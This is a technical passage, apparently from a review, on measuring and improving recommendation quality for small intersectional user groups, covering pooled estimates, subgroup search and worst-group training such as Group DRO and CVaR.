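Checking each of a million users against all the others would take about a trillion comparisons, so the audit certifies a weaker property. In the paper's experiments, this property allows at most 10% of users to be envious, and a user counts as envious only if more than 10% of other people's recommendations would be clearly better for them. Certifying this at 95% confidence takes 75 comparisons for each of 41 users, however many users the service has.

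That tolerance is far too loose for thousands of small groups. In the service with a million users, 100,000 could be envious, enough to fill about 900 of the 9,000 groups. To limit envious users to 100, fewer than one average group, the same formulas require auditing about 41,000 users with 140 comparisons each. Even then, the audit could miss people with rare tastes, because someone who would be better served by the recommendations of only 1% of users does not count as envious under the 10% rule.

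A recommender can also be envy-free while serving everyone badly. When Do and colleagues simplified their model until it gave everyone the same popular items, envy disappeared. If a system never recommends a small group's favourite music to anyone, the group's members have no reason to prefer another user's list.

### Who the badly served users are

Health researchers have long disagreed about whether to measure inequality across individuals or between social groups. *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities* describes a British case in which the two approaches produced opposite results. One report found that mortality differences between social classes in England and Wales grew steadily from 1955 to 1972. Other researchers measured how much individual lifespans varied and concluded that inequality had fallen over the same period.

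Arcaya, Arcaya and Subramanian (2015), in *Inequalities in health*, explain the case for measuring inequality across individuals and the case for measuring it between groups. Measuring across individuals helps when comparing countries, because caste matters in only a few of them and definitions of race vary. It also avoids wrong assumptions about which groups matter. A global recommender with thousands of possible groupings has the same difficulties. But measures across individuals cannot show who fares better or worse, or whether the difference is unjust.

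The Gini index has this limitation by design, because it ignores whose scores they are. Suppose the music service swapped the scores of the 1,000 women over 50 in Peru with those of 1,000 listeners chosen at random from everyone else. The gap between these women and other listeners would almost disappear, but the Gini index across individuals would not change.

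## Estimating quality for small groups and searching for badly served ones

To find out who is badly served, an audit needs an estimate of recommendation quality for each group. Analysts can improve the estimates for small groups by borrowing data from related ones. They also need a way to choose which groups to check, because a few dozen attributes can define more groups than a computer could check one by one.

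### Mixing a group's own average with a prediction

There are two simple ways to estimate a small group's quality. The group's own average has no systematic error but is very noisy. The average over all users has little noise but contains almost no information about the group. Partial pooling mixes the two:

estimate = w × the group's own average + (1 − w) × a prediction from other groups.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, derive the weight by assuming that the groups' true averages follow a bell curve around the prediction:

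w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true group averages, σ is the spread of individual users' scores, and n is the number of users in the group. The term σ²/n is the sampling noise in the group's average. As n grows, this noise shrinks and w approaches 1.

Suppose the overall average NDCG is 0.23 and σ is 0.33, as on MovieLens, and τ is 0.02. For a group of 50, τ² is 0.0004 and σ²/n is 0.0022, so w is 0.0004/0.0026, or about 0.155. The table shows the results when a group's own average is 0.10 and the prediction is the overall average.

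| Users | Standard error of own average | w if τ = 0.02 | Estimate | w if τ = 0.05 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.148 | 0.018 | 0.228 | 0.103 | 0.217 |
| 50 | 0.047 | 0.155 | 0.210 | 0.534 | 0.161 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.948 | 0.107 | 0.991 | 0.101 |

With τ = 0.02, a group needs 272 users before its own average counts for half of its estimate, compared with 44 users when τ = 0.05. An analyst can estimate τ from the data using the corrected variance described earlier. If the estimated τ is zero, every group gets the same quality estimate.

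When τ is 0.02, pooling reduces the typical error from 0.047 to 0.018 for a group of 50, and from 0.148 to just under 0.020 for a group of five. But assuming that every group is exactly average would give a typical error of 0.020, so the pooled estimate for a group of five contains almost no information about those five users.

Herlihy and colleagues estimate σ by combining the spread from all groups into one figure. In their tests, 95% confidence intervals based on this shared figure contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on each group's own spread missed it too often.

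### Predicting a group's quality from its attributes

Pooling towards the overall average ignores which groups are related. A better prediction for women over 50 in Peru would use the results for women, for people over 50 and for users in Peru. Suppose women score 0.01 below average, people over 50 0.02 below and users in Peru 0.03 below. If these effects add up, the prediction is 0.17 instead of the overall average of 0.23. If the remaining differences between groups still have a standard deviation of 0.02, the pooled estimate for a group of 50 users with a measured average of 0.10 is about 0.16 instead of 0.21.

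Adding up attribute effects would fail completely in the gerrymandered film service, where every single-attribute average was 0.40, so the model also needs a term for each intersection. Herlihy and colleagues include both kinds of term in what they call structured regression. In their medical example, race, age and gender define 32 groups, and the model has ten terms for single attribute values and one for each group.

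Because the model has a separate term for every group, without a penalty it would just return each group's own noisy average. The researchers therefore use the lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large terms and sets many of them to zero. A very large penalty would make the model return the same number for every group, so they choose its size by repeatedly fitting the model on nine-tenths of the data and checking it on the rest. Larger groups count for more in the fit.

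They tested the method on records of diabetes patients at 130 US hospitals. They trained a classifier to predict which patients would return within 30 days, and treated its results on 73,988 other admissions as the truth. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 and used each one to estimate the true results for every group. In a sample of that size, eight of the 32 groups had fewer than ten people, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

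Structured regression was substantially more accurate than plain group averages on six measures, including accuracy and the false negative rate. The paper shows the errors only in charts, but describes the improvement for groups of 25 or fewer as "particularly dramatic". The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as intended. Two simpler methods, including the weighted mix above, did almost as well, which suggests that most of the benefit came from pooling rather than from the more detailed model. Statistical tests detected no differences between groups on three of the six measures, so pooling could add little error there.

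Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, let the data decide how much to pool at each level. Their model for gender and age is

group's quality = starting value + shared shift + gender effect + age effect + effect of the combination.

The method estimates a separate variance for each effect. If groups differ by age but hardly by gender, it pools strongly across genders and weakly across age bands. With four attributes, it estimates only 16 variances, however many groups the attributes define. SureMap was competitive with earlier methods on speech recognition and tabular data, and clearly better in some tests with intersectional groups.

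It improved further when several organisations using the same AI model shared results. They need only share group averages, group sizes and an estimate of the spread, not individual records. A company that runs one recommender in several countries or apps could try the same approach.

### Using the method with NDCG

These models need a measured average for each group, so NDCG can replace classification error. The analyst would average each user's NDCG over all their lists, then calculate the group averages and a shared spread across users. The rest of the method stays the same.

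The closest existing test uses speech recognition, where the score for each audio clip is the share of words the software gets wrong. Herlihy and colleagues analysed 4,282 clips from 105 speakers, using five commercial systems. They found strong evidence of an extra effect at the intersection of race and gender when they treated the clips as independent, but once they averaged each speaker's scores, separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the results. An analyst who treats 20 recommendation lists from one listener as if they came from 20 listeners could make the same mistake and report an intersectional effect without good evidence for it.

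The regression can also include variables that might explain a group's low NDCG, such as the length of users' histories. If history length does explain it, engineers have a better idea of what to fix. Herlihy and colleagues point out that such an explanation does not reduce the harm.

They tested the method on only two kinds of data and recommend further checks before using it on other kinds. With recommender scores, a single shared σ may be wrong for the groups with the fewest hits.

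### Pooling for differential fairness

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* applies pooling to differential fairness, whose score ε depends on the largest ratio between two groups' outcome rates. The paper's main model predicts each group's rate from separate attribute effects, then adjusts that prediction when the data justify it. The model also learns how large the adjustments should be.

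The researchers included pooled models in the test described earlier, which estimated ε from 1% samples of the Adult Income data (with groups defined by race, gender and nationality) and the COMPAS data. The average errors in ε were:

| Method | Adult Income | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain group rates | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Smoothed group rates | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Attribute effects only | 0.57 | 0.21 |
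| Attribute effects, with room for each group to differ | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Neural network | 2.21 | 0.88 |

An error of 0.34 means that the estimated ratio is typically off by a factor of 1.4. The choice of model also matters, since the neural network did worse than no pooling on both data sets. On the Adult data, the audited classifier was a simple logistic regression, which may have favoured pooling models of a similar form. A recommender's errors could follow a more complicated pattern.

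### How pooling can hide harm

Pooling works badly for a group that is very different from related groups, which may be the kind of group an audit is meant to find. For example, a group of 31 users might have a true NDCG of 0.13, while women, older users and users in the same region all average 0.23. With τ = 0.02, the weight on the group's own data is 0.10. Even if the group's measured average is exactly right, the pooled estimate is 0.22, so a shortfall of 0.10 appears to be 0.01.

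The pooled estimate's 95% interval makes this worse, because it runs from about 0.18 to 0.26 and excludes the true value. The interval from the group's own data, 0.01 to 0.25, includes the true value but is too wide to be much use. The pooled interval is narrow because, under the model, a group this unusual almost never occurs.

The formula minimises the average error over many groups, but it can still make a large error for a few. The speech data show the same tendency on a small scale. Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and structured regression moved both estimates towards the middle. It moved them further when the analysis counted speakers instead of clips, because there were fewer speakers than clips.

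Social scientists often want pooling to pull estimates towards the mean. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt*, a study of welfare claims, divides people into 180 groups by gender, age, migration background and education. It pools estimated interaction effects in this way to reduce false positives in small groups. False negatives also matter in an audit. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian estimates may be more accurate, but argue that these estimates don't support the same statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval.

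Pooled estimates also make the groups look more similar than they are. In the service with 9,000 groups of 111 users, the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.02. Noise would raise the standard deviation of the measured averages to 0.037, and pooling would reduce it to 0.011. A disparity score calculated from pooled estimates would then be too low.

It would be safer for an audit to publish each group's own average and interval next to its pooled estimate. A large difference between the group's average and the pooled estimate is a reason to collect more data on that group rather than dismiss its low score.

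### Turning the audit into a search

A computer can easily calculate averages for all 15,707 broad and narrow groups in the example service, but this becomes impossible as the number of attributes grows. Thirty attributes with two values each define about 206 trillion groups if each attribute can also be left unspecified.

Kearns and colleagues avoid listing the groups by training a model to find the worst violation, meaning the largest gap after weighting by group share. Their method is for classifiers, but the same arithmetic works for NDCG:

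1. Subtract each user's NDCG from the overall average, so that badly served users get positive numbers and well-served users get negative ones.
2. Train a model to select users by their attributes alone, so that the numbers of the selected users add up to as much as possible.
3. Divide this total by the number of all users. The result is the selected group's share multiplied by its average shortfall.
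4. Reverse the signs and repeat to find the group with the largest advantage.

In the music service with 200,000 listeners, the 1,000 women over 50 in Peru have a share of 0.005 and a shortfall of 0.30, so their violation is 0.0015.

The second step, predicting who is badly served, is an ordinary learning problem. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels somewhat better than chance. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can always solve this problem, even for simple rules such as "woman and over 50 and in Peru".

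The proof concerns the worst case, and common learning methods often work well on real data. The researchers used linear regression to search data on 1,994 US communities, with 18 attributes that mostly described race. Each group consisted of communities whose weighted sum of attributes passed a threshold, so a group could be hard to describe in words. Finding a violation proves that it exists in the data, but one may still exist if the search finds nothing.

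Weighting by group share also steers the search away from small groups. Suppose a service with a million users gives useless recommendations to a group of 111, so their NDCG is zero while the average is 0.23. The group's violation is 0.000111 × 0.23, or about 0.00003. If women make up half of users and their NDCG is 0.0001 below average, their violation is 0.00005, so the search would rank this trivial gap as worse.

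This weighting discounts small groups more than is needed to account for noise. Dividing each gap by its standard error instead would put the group of 111 about seven standard errors below average, and women only about 0.2 below.

### Finding divergent groups in rankings

Pastor and Bonchi (2024), in *Intersectional fair ranking via subgroup divergence*, use a test of this kind, building on the approach of *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021). They call a group disadvantaged if its divergence, the group's average score minus the overall average, is more than two standard errors below zero. The scores belong to people ranked by an algorithm, such as applicants, but an analyst could use users' NDCG instead.

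The search uses frequent-pattern mining, a technique for finding combinations that occur often in a large table. The analyst sets a minimum frequency, here 1% of the population. If women in Peru make up less than that, so must women over 50 in Peru, and the search can skip every narrower group within women in Peru. This makes the search faster and excludes the smallest groups, whose averages are the noisiest.

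Their main example ranks 21,791 law students by admission test score. The search found 11 disadvantaged groups and four advantaged ones, including these:

| Group | Share of students | Divergence in test score |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 4% | −7.70 |
| Black men | 2% | −6.77 |
| All women | 44% | −0.49 |
| White women | 35% | +0.48 |

An audit by gender alone would have made it seem that all women needed help, although white women scored above average. Raising every woman's score would have pushed Black men further down the ranking.

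The 1% threshold excluded any group with fewer than 218 students. Mexican students averaged 3.84 points below the overall mean and Mexican men 3.68 below, so Mexican women must have averaged more than 3.84 below. Yet they are not among the 11 disadvantaged groups, almost certainly because they made up less than 1% of students. Pastor and Bonchi then adjust the scores until no disadvantaged group remains, but this result covers only groups that met the threshold.

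On a service with a million users, a 1% threshold would exclude every group with fewer than 10,000 users, so at most 100 of the 9,000 narrowest groups could pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% would admit groups of 100 users but lead to many false alarms. If all 9,000 groups were large enough to test and equally well served, a cutoff of two standard errors would flag about 200 as disadvantaged by chance.

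Searches can also report the same problem many times. In a synthetic test with five binary attributes, researchers lowered the scores of people who matched either of two patterns. The search reported 97 of the 242 possible groups as disadvantaged, because many groups overlapped with those patterns. An analyst would still have to work out which attributes were responsible.

### Confirming a group on fresh data

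The group that ranks last in a search usually does so partly by chance. In the example with 9,000 groups of 111 users and a τ of 0.02, the lowest measured average would be about 0.09. That group's true average would typically be about 0.19, so most of its apparent shortfall of 0.14 would disappear in new data. Partial pooling predicts a remaining shortfall of about 0.04, which is the measured 0.14 multiplied by 0.29, the weight for a group of 111 users.

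More flexible searches make the problem worse. Kearns and colleagues note that if an auditor may define groups after seeing the errors, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group it misclassified. They therefore limit the search to a restricted family of rules for defining groups, and show that the search's results carry over to new data if the sample is large enough. Their experiments treat the 1,994 communities as the whole population, so they don't test whether the same groups would be treated unfairly in other data.

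A simple safeguard is to divide users at random into two halves, search one half for badly served groups, and test the resulting shortlist on the other. *Tempo* (2025), a tool for designing predictive models, includes a similar check that a group differs from the average in both sets. The test on the second half needs a correction only for the groups on the shortlist. With ten groups instead of 9,000, the Bonferroni threshold falls from about 4.5 standard errors to 2.8. However, a group of 111 has only about 55 users in each half. A live service could avoid splitting its users by testing the shortlist on users who arrive later.

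Other methods account for the search without splitting the data. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to calculate bounds on disparities that hold for all groups in a large family at once. An auditor can use these bounds to flag a group or to certify that the model performs adequately for it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead limits the expected proportion of flagged groups that are false alarms. This is more practical than avoiding every false alarm if the next step is only to collect more data.

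### Little use in recommender research so far

Little work from 2025 or 2026 uses partial pooling or group search to audit recommendation quality for users. Other fields have used pooling for longer, and *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* collects advice for health researchers who use it to study intersectional groups.

Recent recommender papers still report plain averages for very small groups. *RouteRec* (2026) tests a method for choosing a recommender for each user. In a group of 18 users defined by their activity, the method put a relevant item in the top ten for 37.0% of users, compared with 33.3% for a standard text-matching method, a difference of less than one user. The paper does warn that such small groups leave substantial uncertainty.

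*Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025) describes Group Validation, the method most similar to group search. Group Validation clusters users by their ratings and measures accuracy in each cluster, so it needs no demographic data. But the clustering doesn't take recommendation quality into account, so badly served users could be scattered across all the clusters.

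## Training a recommender to protect its worst-served groups

An audit can find badly served groups, but improving their recommendations usually means changing how the model learns. During training, the model predicts choices that users have already made, and a number called the loss measures how wrong each prediction was. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the item the user chose. This loss is 0.7 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. A model that gives each of 17,803 products in a catalogue the same probability has a loss of 9.8.

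Standard training reduces the average loss over all users. If a group contains 0.01% of users and its loss rises from 5 to 9, the average rises by only 0.0004, so standard training does little to prevent this increase. Worst-group training instead reduces the loss of the worst-served group. Researchers usually treat it as a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which prepares a model for the worst of many possible mixes of users.

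### Four ways to weight users

Recommenders typically learn from small random batches, such as 256 users at a time. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model slightly to reduce a weighted sum of the users' losses. Standard training gives everyone the same weight. Four other methods choose the weights differently:

| Method | What it stores | How the weights change | What it needs to know |
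|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-size reweighting | One fixed weight per group | They stay the same | Each user's group and its size |
| Group DRO | One weight per group | Groups with high losses in the latest batch gain weight | Each user's group |
| Streaming DRO | One weight and one running average loss per group | Groups with high running averages gain weight | Each user's group |
| CVaR | Nothing about groups | The highest-loss users in each batch get all the weight | Nothing about groups |

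Inverse-size reweighting weights each user by the total number of users divided by the size of the user's group, so that all groups count equally. In a service with a million users, a member of a group of 18,000 gets a weight of 56, while a user alone in a group gets a weight of a million. Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, also tried the logarithm of these weights, which cuts the ratio between the two weights from 18,000 to 3.4.

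Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the version of Group DRO that recommender researchers later adapted. It works like this:

1. Give all groups the same weight.
2. For each batch, calculate the average loss of each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
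4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, then move on to the next batch.

Suppose two groups have losses of 4 and 6, and η is 0.01. After one batch, their weights change from 0.500 each to 0.495 and 0.505. If the losses stayed the same for 100 batches, the weights would be 0.12 and 0.88. In practice, the second group's loss should fall as its weight rises, and the weights then change more slowly.

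Streaming DRO replaces the loss from the latest batch with a running average, typically 0.9 times the previous average plus 0.1 times the new loss. This makes the weights less sensitive to one unusual batch.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) trains the model only on the users with the highest losses, regardless of their groups. The engineer chooses the fraction α of users to include. With α = 0.1 and a batch of 250, training uses the 25 worst-predicted users and skips the other 225 until they appear in another batch.

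### Results with a few groups

Wen, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, introduced Streaming DRO and tested it on film ratings and Amazon book reviews, each with about 137,000 users. They sorted users into three groups by how much of their history consisted of popular items. The table shows recall at 100:

| Method | Films, worst group | Films, all users | Books, worst group | Books, all users |
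|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.193 | 0.356 | 0.123 | 0.130 |
| Inverse-size reweighting | 0.192 | 0.357 | 0.118 | 0.130 |
| Group DRO | 0.218 | 0.358 | 0.132 | 0.142 |
| Streaming DRO | 0.222 | 0.365 | 0.139 | 0.146 |

Inverse-size reweighting failed on the book data because the smallest group wasn't the worst served. Readers of niche books, the smallest group at 13% of users, already had the highest recall. Giving them more weight raised their recall from 0.153 to 0.194, while recall for readers of popular books fell from 0.129 to 0.119. Group DRO and Streaming DRO avoid this problem because they weight groups by loss instead of size.

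The researchers also simulated a film service that retrained its model ten times on users' responses to its own recommendations. Under standard training, the share of niche viewers' recommendations that were relevant fell from 0.30 to 0.09, although the average over all users hardly changed. Under DRO, the worst group's results stayed steady. Because the researchers assumed what each type of viewer would like, the simulation shows how a group could fall further behind over time but doesn't measure how often this happens.

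Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on image and text classification and found that it can fail to protect small groups when a large neural network memorises its training data. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so no group looks badly served and the weights have almost no effect. On photographs of faces, the worst-served group was blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Test accuracy for this group was 41.1% under both standard training and Group DRO.

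Group DRO worked much better when a penalty on large parameter values prevented memorisation. Accuracy for the worst group rose to 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for standard training with the same kind of penalty. Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.5%. An engineer who adds Group DRO to a recommender without also limiting memorisation may therefore see no benefit.

### Why group weights fail with thousands of groups

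The main experiments by Wen and by Sagawa used three to six groups. With 9,000 groups, the weights would be hard to keep accurate, though they would be easy to store, since even Streaming DRO needs only 18,000 numbers.

A batch of 256 users can include at most 256 of the 9,000 groups, so it provides no information about at least 97% of them. A group with 0.01% of users appears in about 2.5% of batches (1 − 0.9999²⁵⁶), almost always with a single user, whose loss is then the batch's only estimate of the group's loss.

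Small groups can even lose weight while their losses are high. Suppose a large group appears in every batch with a loss of 5, and a small group appears in one of every 40 batches with a loss of 9. If η is 0.01 and the software changes a group's weight only when the group appears, 40 batches multiply the large group's weight by 7.4 and the small group's by 1.09. After rescaling, the small group has less weight relative to the large group than it did before, although the system serves the large group much better.

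A running average reduces the noise in a group's loss estimate but relies on older data. Streaming DRO usually gives each new loss a weight of 0.1, which makes the estimate about as precise as an average over 19 users. A group that appears once in 40 batches, with one user each time, needs around 760 batches to supply 19 users, and the model changes throughout that time. If the software records a loss of zero when a group is absent, rather than leaving the estimate unchanged, the estimate falls to 1.5% of its value after 40 batches without the group (0.9⁴⁰).

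The engineer could draw one user from every group at each step, as in Wen and colleagues' description of the algorithm. With 9,000 groups, each step would need about 35 times as many users as a batch of 256. A user who is alone in a group would appear in every step, 18,000 times as often as each member of a group of 18,000. Wen and colleagues warn that such oversampling makes a model prone to overfitting, which means learning quirks of a few users instead of patterns that hold for new data.

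There is also a theoretical reason to expect slow training. For bowl-shaped losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error that remains after T steps. Ignoring a logarithmic term, this limit is proportional to the number of groups divided by √T. Going from six groups to 9,000 is a 1,500-fold increase, so the same guarantee needs more than two million times as many steps. Training may be faster in practice because the result is only an upper limit.

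A small group's training loss, even if it is accurate, can be a poor guide to how well the system will serve that group. On one of Sagawa and colleagues' image data sets, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, which had 56 images, but 1.0 point lower for the largest. They compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. The best setting, C = 2, raised accuracy for the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5%.

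The same adjustment would cause problems with thousands of groups. With C = 2, it adds 2 to the loss of a group of one user, 0.27 for a group of 56, and only 0.015 for a group of 18,000. Training could then concentrate on the smallest groups, even if the recommender already served them well.

Group DRO and Streaming DRO also require every training user's group label, but many users don't disclose all their attributes. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) applies the worst-case idea by training a model to remain fair across a range of possible distributions of the missing attributes. This addresses the uncertainty about who belongs to a group but adds no data on the group's tastes.

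### What CVaR guarantees

CVaR avoids these problems with labels and group weights, and it provides a guarantee for groups that nobody has named. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) defines the CVaR loss for N users as the highest possible weighted average of their losses, where the weights add up to one and none exceeds 1/(αN). When αN is a whole number, this is the average of the αN highest losses.

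The guarantee follows from the limit on the weights. If a group contains a share p of the N users, dividing all the weight equally among its pN members gives each a weight of 1/(pN). When p is at least α, this weight is within the limit, so the group's average loss is one of the weighted averages. The CVaR loss is the maximum of these averages, so the group's average loss cannot exceed it.

If the group's share is smaller than α, its members can receive at most 1/(αN) each, or p/α in total. As long as losses are never negative, this gives a weaker bound:

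group's average loss ≤ (α/p) × CVaR loss.

With α = 0.1, the bound is 100 times weaker for a group with 0.1% of users than for one with 10%. If the CVaR loss is 6, the larger group's average training loss is guaranteed to be at most 6, but the smaller group's bound is 600. Recommending at random from a catalogue of 17,803 products gives a loss of only 9.8, so a bound of 600 is too loose to be useful.

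CVaR protects small groups jointly. If 900 badly served groups together contain 10% of users, the average loss across all their users cannot exceed the CVaR loss, although any one group may have a much higher loss.

Choosing a smaller α extends the full guarantee to smaller groups but makes training harder. At α = 0.001, the worst-predicted 0.1% of a 256-user batch is only about a quarter of a user, so all the weight goes to the single worst-predicted user, as it would at α = 0.0039. Levy and colleagues show that the error from using batches of n users is at most on the order of 1/√(αn) of the largest possible loss. This is about 0.2 for α = 0.1 and 256 users. Keeping it at 0.2 with α = 0.001 would require batches of 25,600 users.

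These limits may be pessimistic, because in Levy and colleagues' image classification tests, the error became negligible with batches as small as ten. But the guarantee applies to training loss, and a recommender can still predict a small group's future choices badly even when it fits their past choices well.

### A test on overlapping groups

Acharya and colleagues at Amazon believed they were the first to use CVaR for worst-group fairness in recommendation. They trained SASRec, a neural network that predicts a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones. Their main data set, Retailrocket, contains 364,943 product views by 22,178 users of an online shop.

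They grouped users by how popular the products in their history were (niche, diverse or popular) and by how long that history was (short, medium or long). Each user belongs to one group of each kind. The researchers ran Group DRO and Streaming DRO separately for each grouping, while CVaR needed no groups. The table shows NDCG at 20:

| Users | Standard training | Streaming DRO, by popularity | Streaming DRO, by history length | CVaR |
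|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | 0.2122 | 0.2181 | 0.2249 | 0.2278 |
| Diverse | 0.2080 | 0.2135 | 0.2264 | 0.2286 |
| Popular | 0.2381 | 0.2459 | 0.2528 | 0.2574 |
| Short history | 0.1859 | 0.1938 | 0.2021 | 0.2068 |
| Medium history | 0.3418 | 0.3445 | 0.3474 | 0.3475 |
| Long history | 0.2364 | 0.2446 | 0.2801 | 0.2787 |
| All users | 0.2230 | 0.2297 | 0.2374 | 0.2409 |

CVaR raised the overall score by 8% and the score for users with long histories by 18%. Streaming DRO did slightly better than CVaR for these users, but only when it grouped users by history length. Even for niche users, grouping by history length worked better than grouping by popularity. An engineer choosing among many user attributes would have no obvious way to know in advance which to group by.

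Gains were smaller on MovieLens, where CVaR raised the overall score from 0.1966 to 0.2037. CVaR again had the best overall score, but Streaming DRO or Group DRO did better for users with medium and long histories.

The comparison slightly favours CVaR, because the researchers tried ten values of α but only five step sizes for the group methods. Every α was at least 0.1, and only about 3% of Retailrocket users had long histories, so even the smallest α gave those users only the weaker bound. The guarantee doesn't explain their improvement, which is an experimental result.

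The researchers describe this as a test with intersecting groups, but on both data sets they scored only the three popularity groups and the three history groups separately. They did not score the nine combinations of these groups, such as niche users with long histories. As in the gerrymandered film service, all six averages could rise while one of the combinations got worse.

They also didn't run Group DRO on the nine combinations. They said that Group DRO cannot handle users who belong to several groups, but each user belongs to exactly one combination, so the method would have applied. If the two groupings were unrelated, the smallest of the nine would have had about 100 users.

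In a separate test with a smaller group, the researchers changed the cut-offs so that only 20 users, or 0.09%, counted as having long histories. The group's NDCG ranged from 0.000 to 0.155 across training methods, but none of the differences from standard training was statistically significant.

Each user had one held-out product. Under standard training, the group's average score was 0.013, which a single user could produce if their product ranked 14th and everyone else scored zero. Inverse-size reweighting raised the average to 0.155, which requires hits for at least four of the 20 users. But it also lowered the overall score from 0.229 to 0.221, a statistically significant drop.

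### Are high-loss users neglected or just unpredictable?

Some users have high losses because their choices are hard to predict. Someone who shares an account with three relatives, or buys gifts for strangers, may be difficult to serve even with unlimited data. CVaR cannot distinguish this person from someone with consistent tastes that the model has never learned. Training may therefore put more weight on noise and less on users whom the model could learn to serve better.

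Group DRO is less vulnerable because unpredictable choices partly cancel out in a group's average. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that if one group's data is much noisier than the others', Group DRO either overfits to the noise or ends with unequal losses.

CVaR may also give small neglected groups little extra weight. Suppose individual losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one group's average is 0.5 higher than everyone else's. With α = 0.1, about 22% of the group's members are in the highest-loss tenth of users, so the group gets 2.2 times its usual weight. If the group contains 0.1% of users, it gets only about 0.2% of the total weight, and the rest goes to high-loss users from other groups.

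Overall quality rose in Acharya and colleagues' experiments, which is the best reply to the objection that CVaR mostly trains on noise. If it did, you would expect the average user's recommendations to get worse. However, the researchers chose the α with the highest overall NDCG on validation data, and an α of 0.95 is almost the same as standard training. Choosing α this way would have filtered out versions of CVaR that did train mostly on noise. So the results suggest that an engineer can tune CVaR to avoid serious harm to the average user, but they don't show that the extra training weight goes to neglected users.

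### Balancing combinations of users and items

ITFR, the method that *Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation* proposes for combinations of user and item groups, adds three parts to standard training.

The first addresses misleadingly low training losses. ITFR finds the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a group's loss fastest, moves them a short distance that way, and measures the loss there. If the loss rises steeply, the model's good fit depends on very precise parameter values and may not carry over to new data. This "sharpness-aware" loss helps identify groups that look well served in training but may not be in testing.

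The next part, collaborative loss balance, adapts Group DRO's weights. Training on one group also affects others because they share users and items. ITFR estimates how much an adjustment for one group would reduce the losses of all groups, with reductions in high losses counting more. A group gains weight if training on it helps badly served groups, even if its own loss is low.

The last part of ITFR, score normalisation, helps keep one kind of relevant item from crowding out another in a user's list. Standard training only requires a relevant item to score higher than irrelevant ones. A user's relevant horror films might score 2 and irrelevant ones 1, while the same user's relevant children's films score 6 and irrelevant ones 5. The margins are equal, but the children's films would fill the list. ITFR limits the gap between the two kinds of film by keeping every score between −τ and τ, where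 τ is a constant.

The researchers tested ITFR on film, news and music data with 12, 12 and 8 combinations, and adapted Group DRO to the same combinations for comparison:

| | Films | News | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter's recall, standard training | 0.240 | 0.270 | 0.054 |
| Worst quarter's recall, Group DRO | 0.274 | 0.271 | 0.090 |
| Worst quarter's recall, ITFR | 0.302 | 0.308 | 0.096 |
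| Overall recall, standard training | 0.379 | 0.349 | 0.148 |
| Overall recall, ITFR | 0.379 | 0.365 | 0.158 |

ITFR improved the worst combinations on all three data sets without lowering overall recall by more than 0.0003. On the film data, recall for women and horror films rose from 0.215 to 0.296. But six of the 12 film combinations got worse results, including men and crime films, where recall fell from 0.398 to 0.364. Overall recall barely changed because losses for well-served combinations offset gains for badly served ones.

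The result on the music data came mostly from using the combinations, since Group DRO did nearly as well. On the news data, loss balancing and score normalisation improved fairness only when used together. Another test on the film data supports training on intersections directly. Group DRO reduced the unevenness somewhat when it used separate weights for user groups and item groups, and reduced it further when it used weights for each combination.

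In another test, the researchers crossed gender with three age bands, making six intersectional user groups and 36 combinations of user group and film genre. Recall for the worst quarter rose from 0.235 to 0.288. This test comes closest to the case of many user groups, but it is still far from 9,000.

ITFR would be hard to scale because it calculates two sets of parameter adjustments for every combination of user group and genre in every batch. With 9,000 user groups and six genres, a batch of 1,024 interactions could include fewer than 2% of the 54,000 combinations.

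### What happens when a group shrinks

Few researchers test how a fairness method copes with less data on a group. Jiang and Fan (2024) did so in *DifFaiRec* for a recommender based on diffusion, a technique from image generation. Their system adds random noise to users' ratings and trains a neural network to remove it and fill in missing ratings. To reduce differences between two groups, such as men and women, the system summarises each group's ratings as a list of numbers, and the network reconstructs each user's ratings using the other group's summary.

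This summary becomes less reliable as a group shrinks. Jiang and Fan randomly removed 50%, 70% and 90% of the smaller group, which was women in MovieLens and people with narrow musical interests in a small Last.fm data set. The error gap below is the difference between the two groups' average prediction errors. DiffRec is a similar recommender without a fairness component.

| Share of smaller group removed | Films, NDCG | Films, error gap | Music, NDCG | Music, error gap |
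|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.559 | 0.019 | 0.184 | 0.563 |
| 50% | 0.553 | 0.022 | 0.176 | 0.578 |
| 70% | 0.549 | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.670 |
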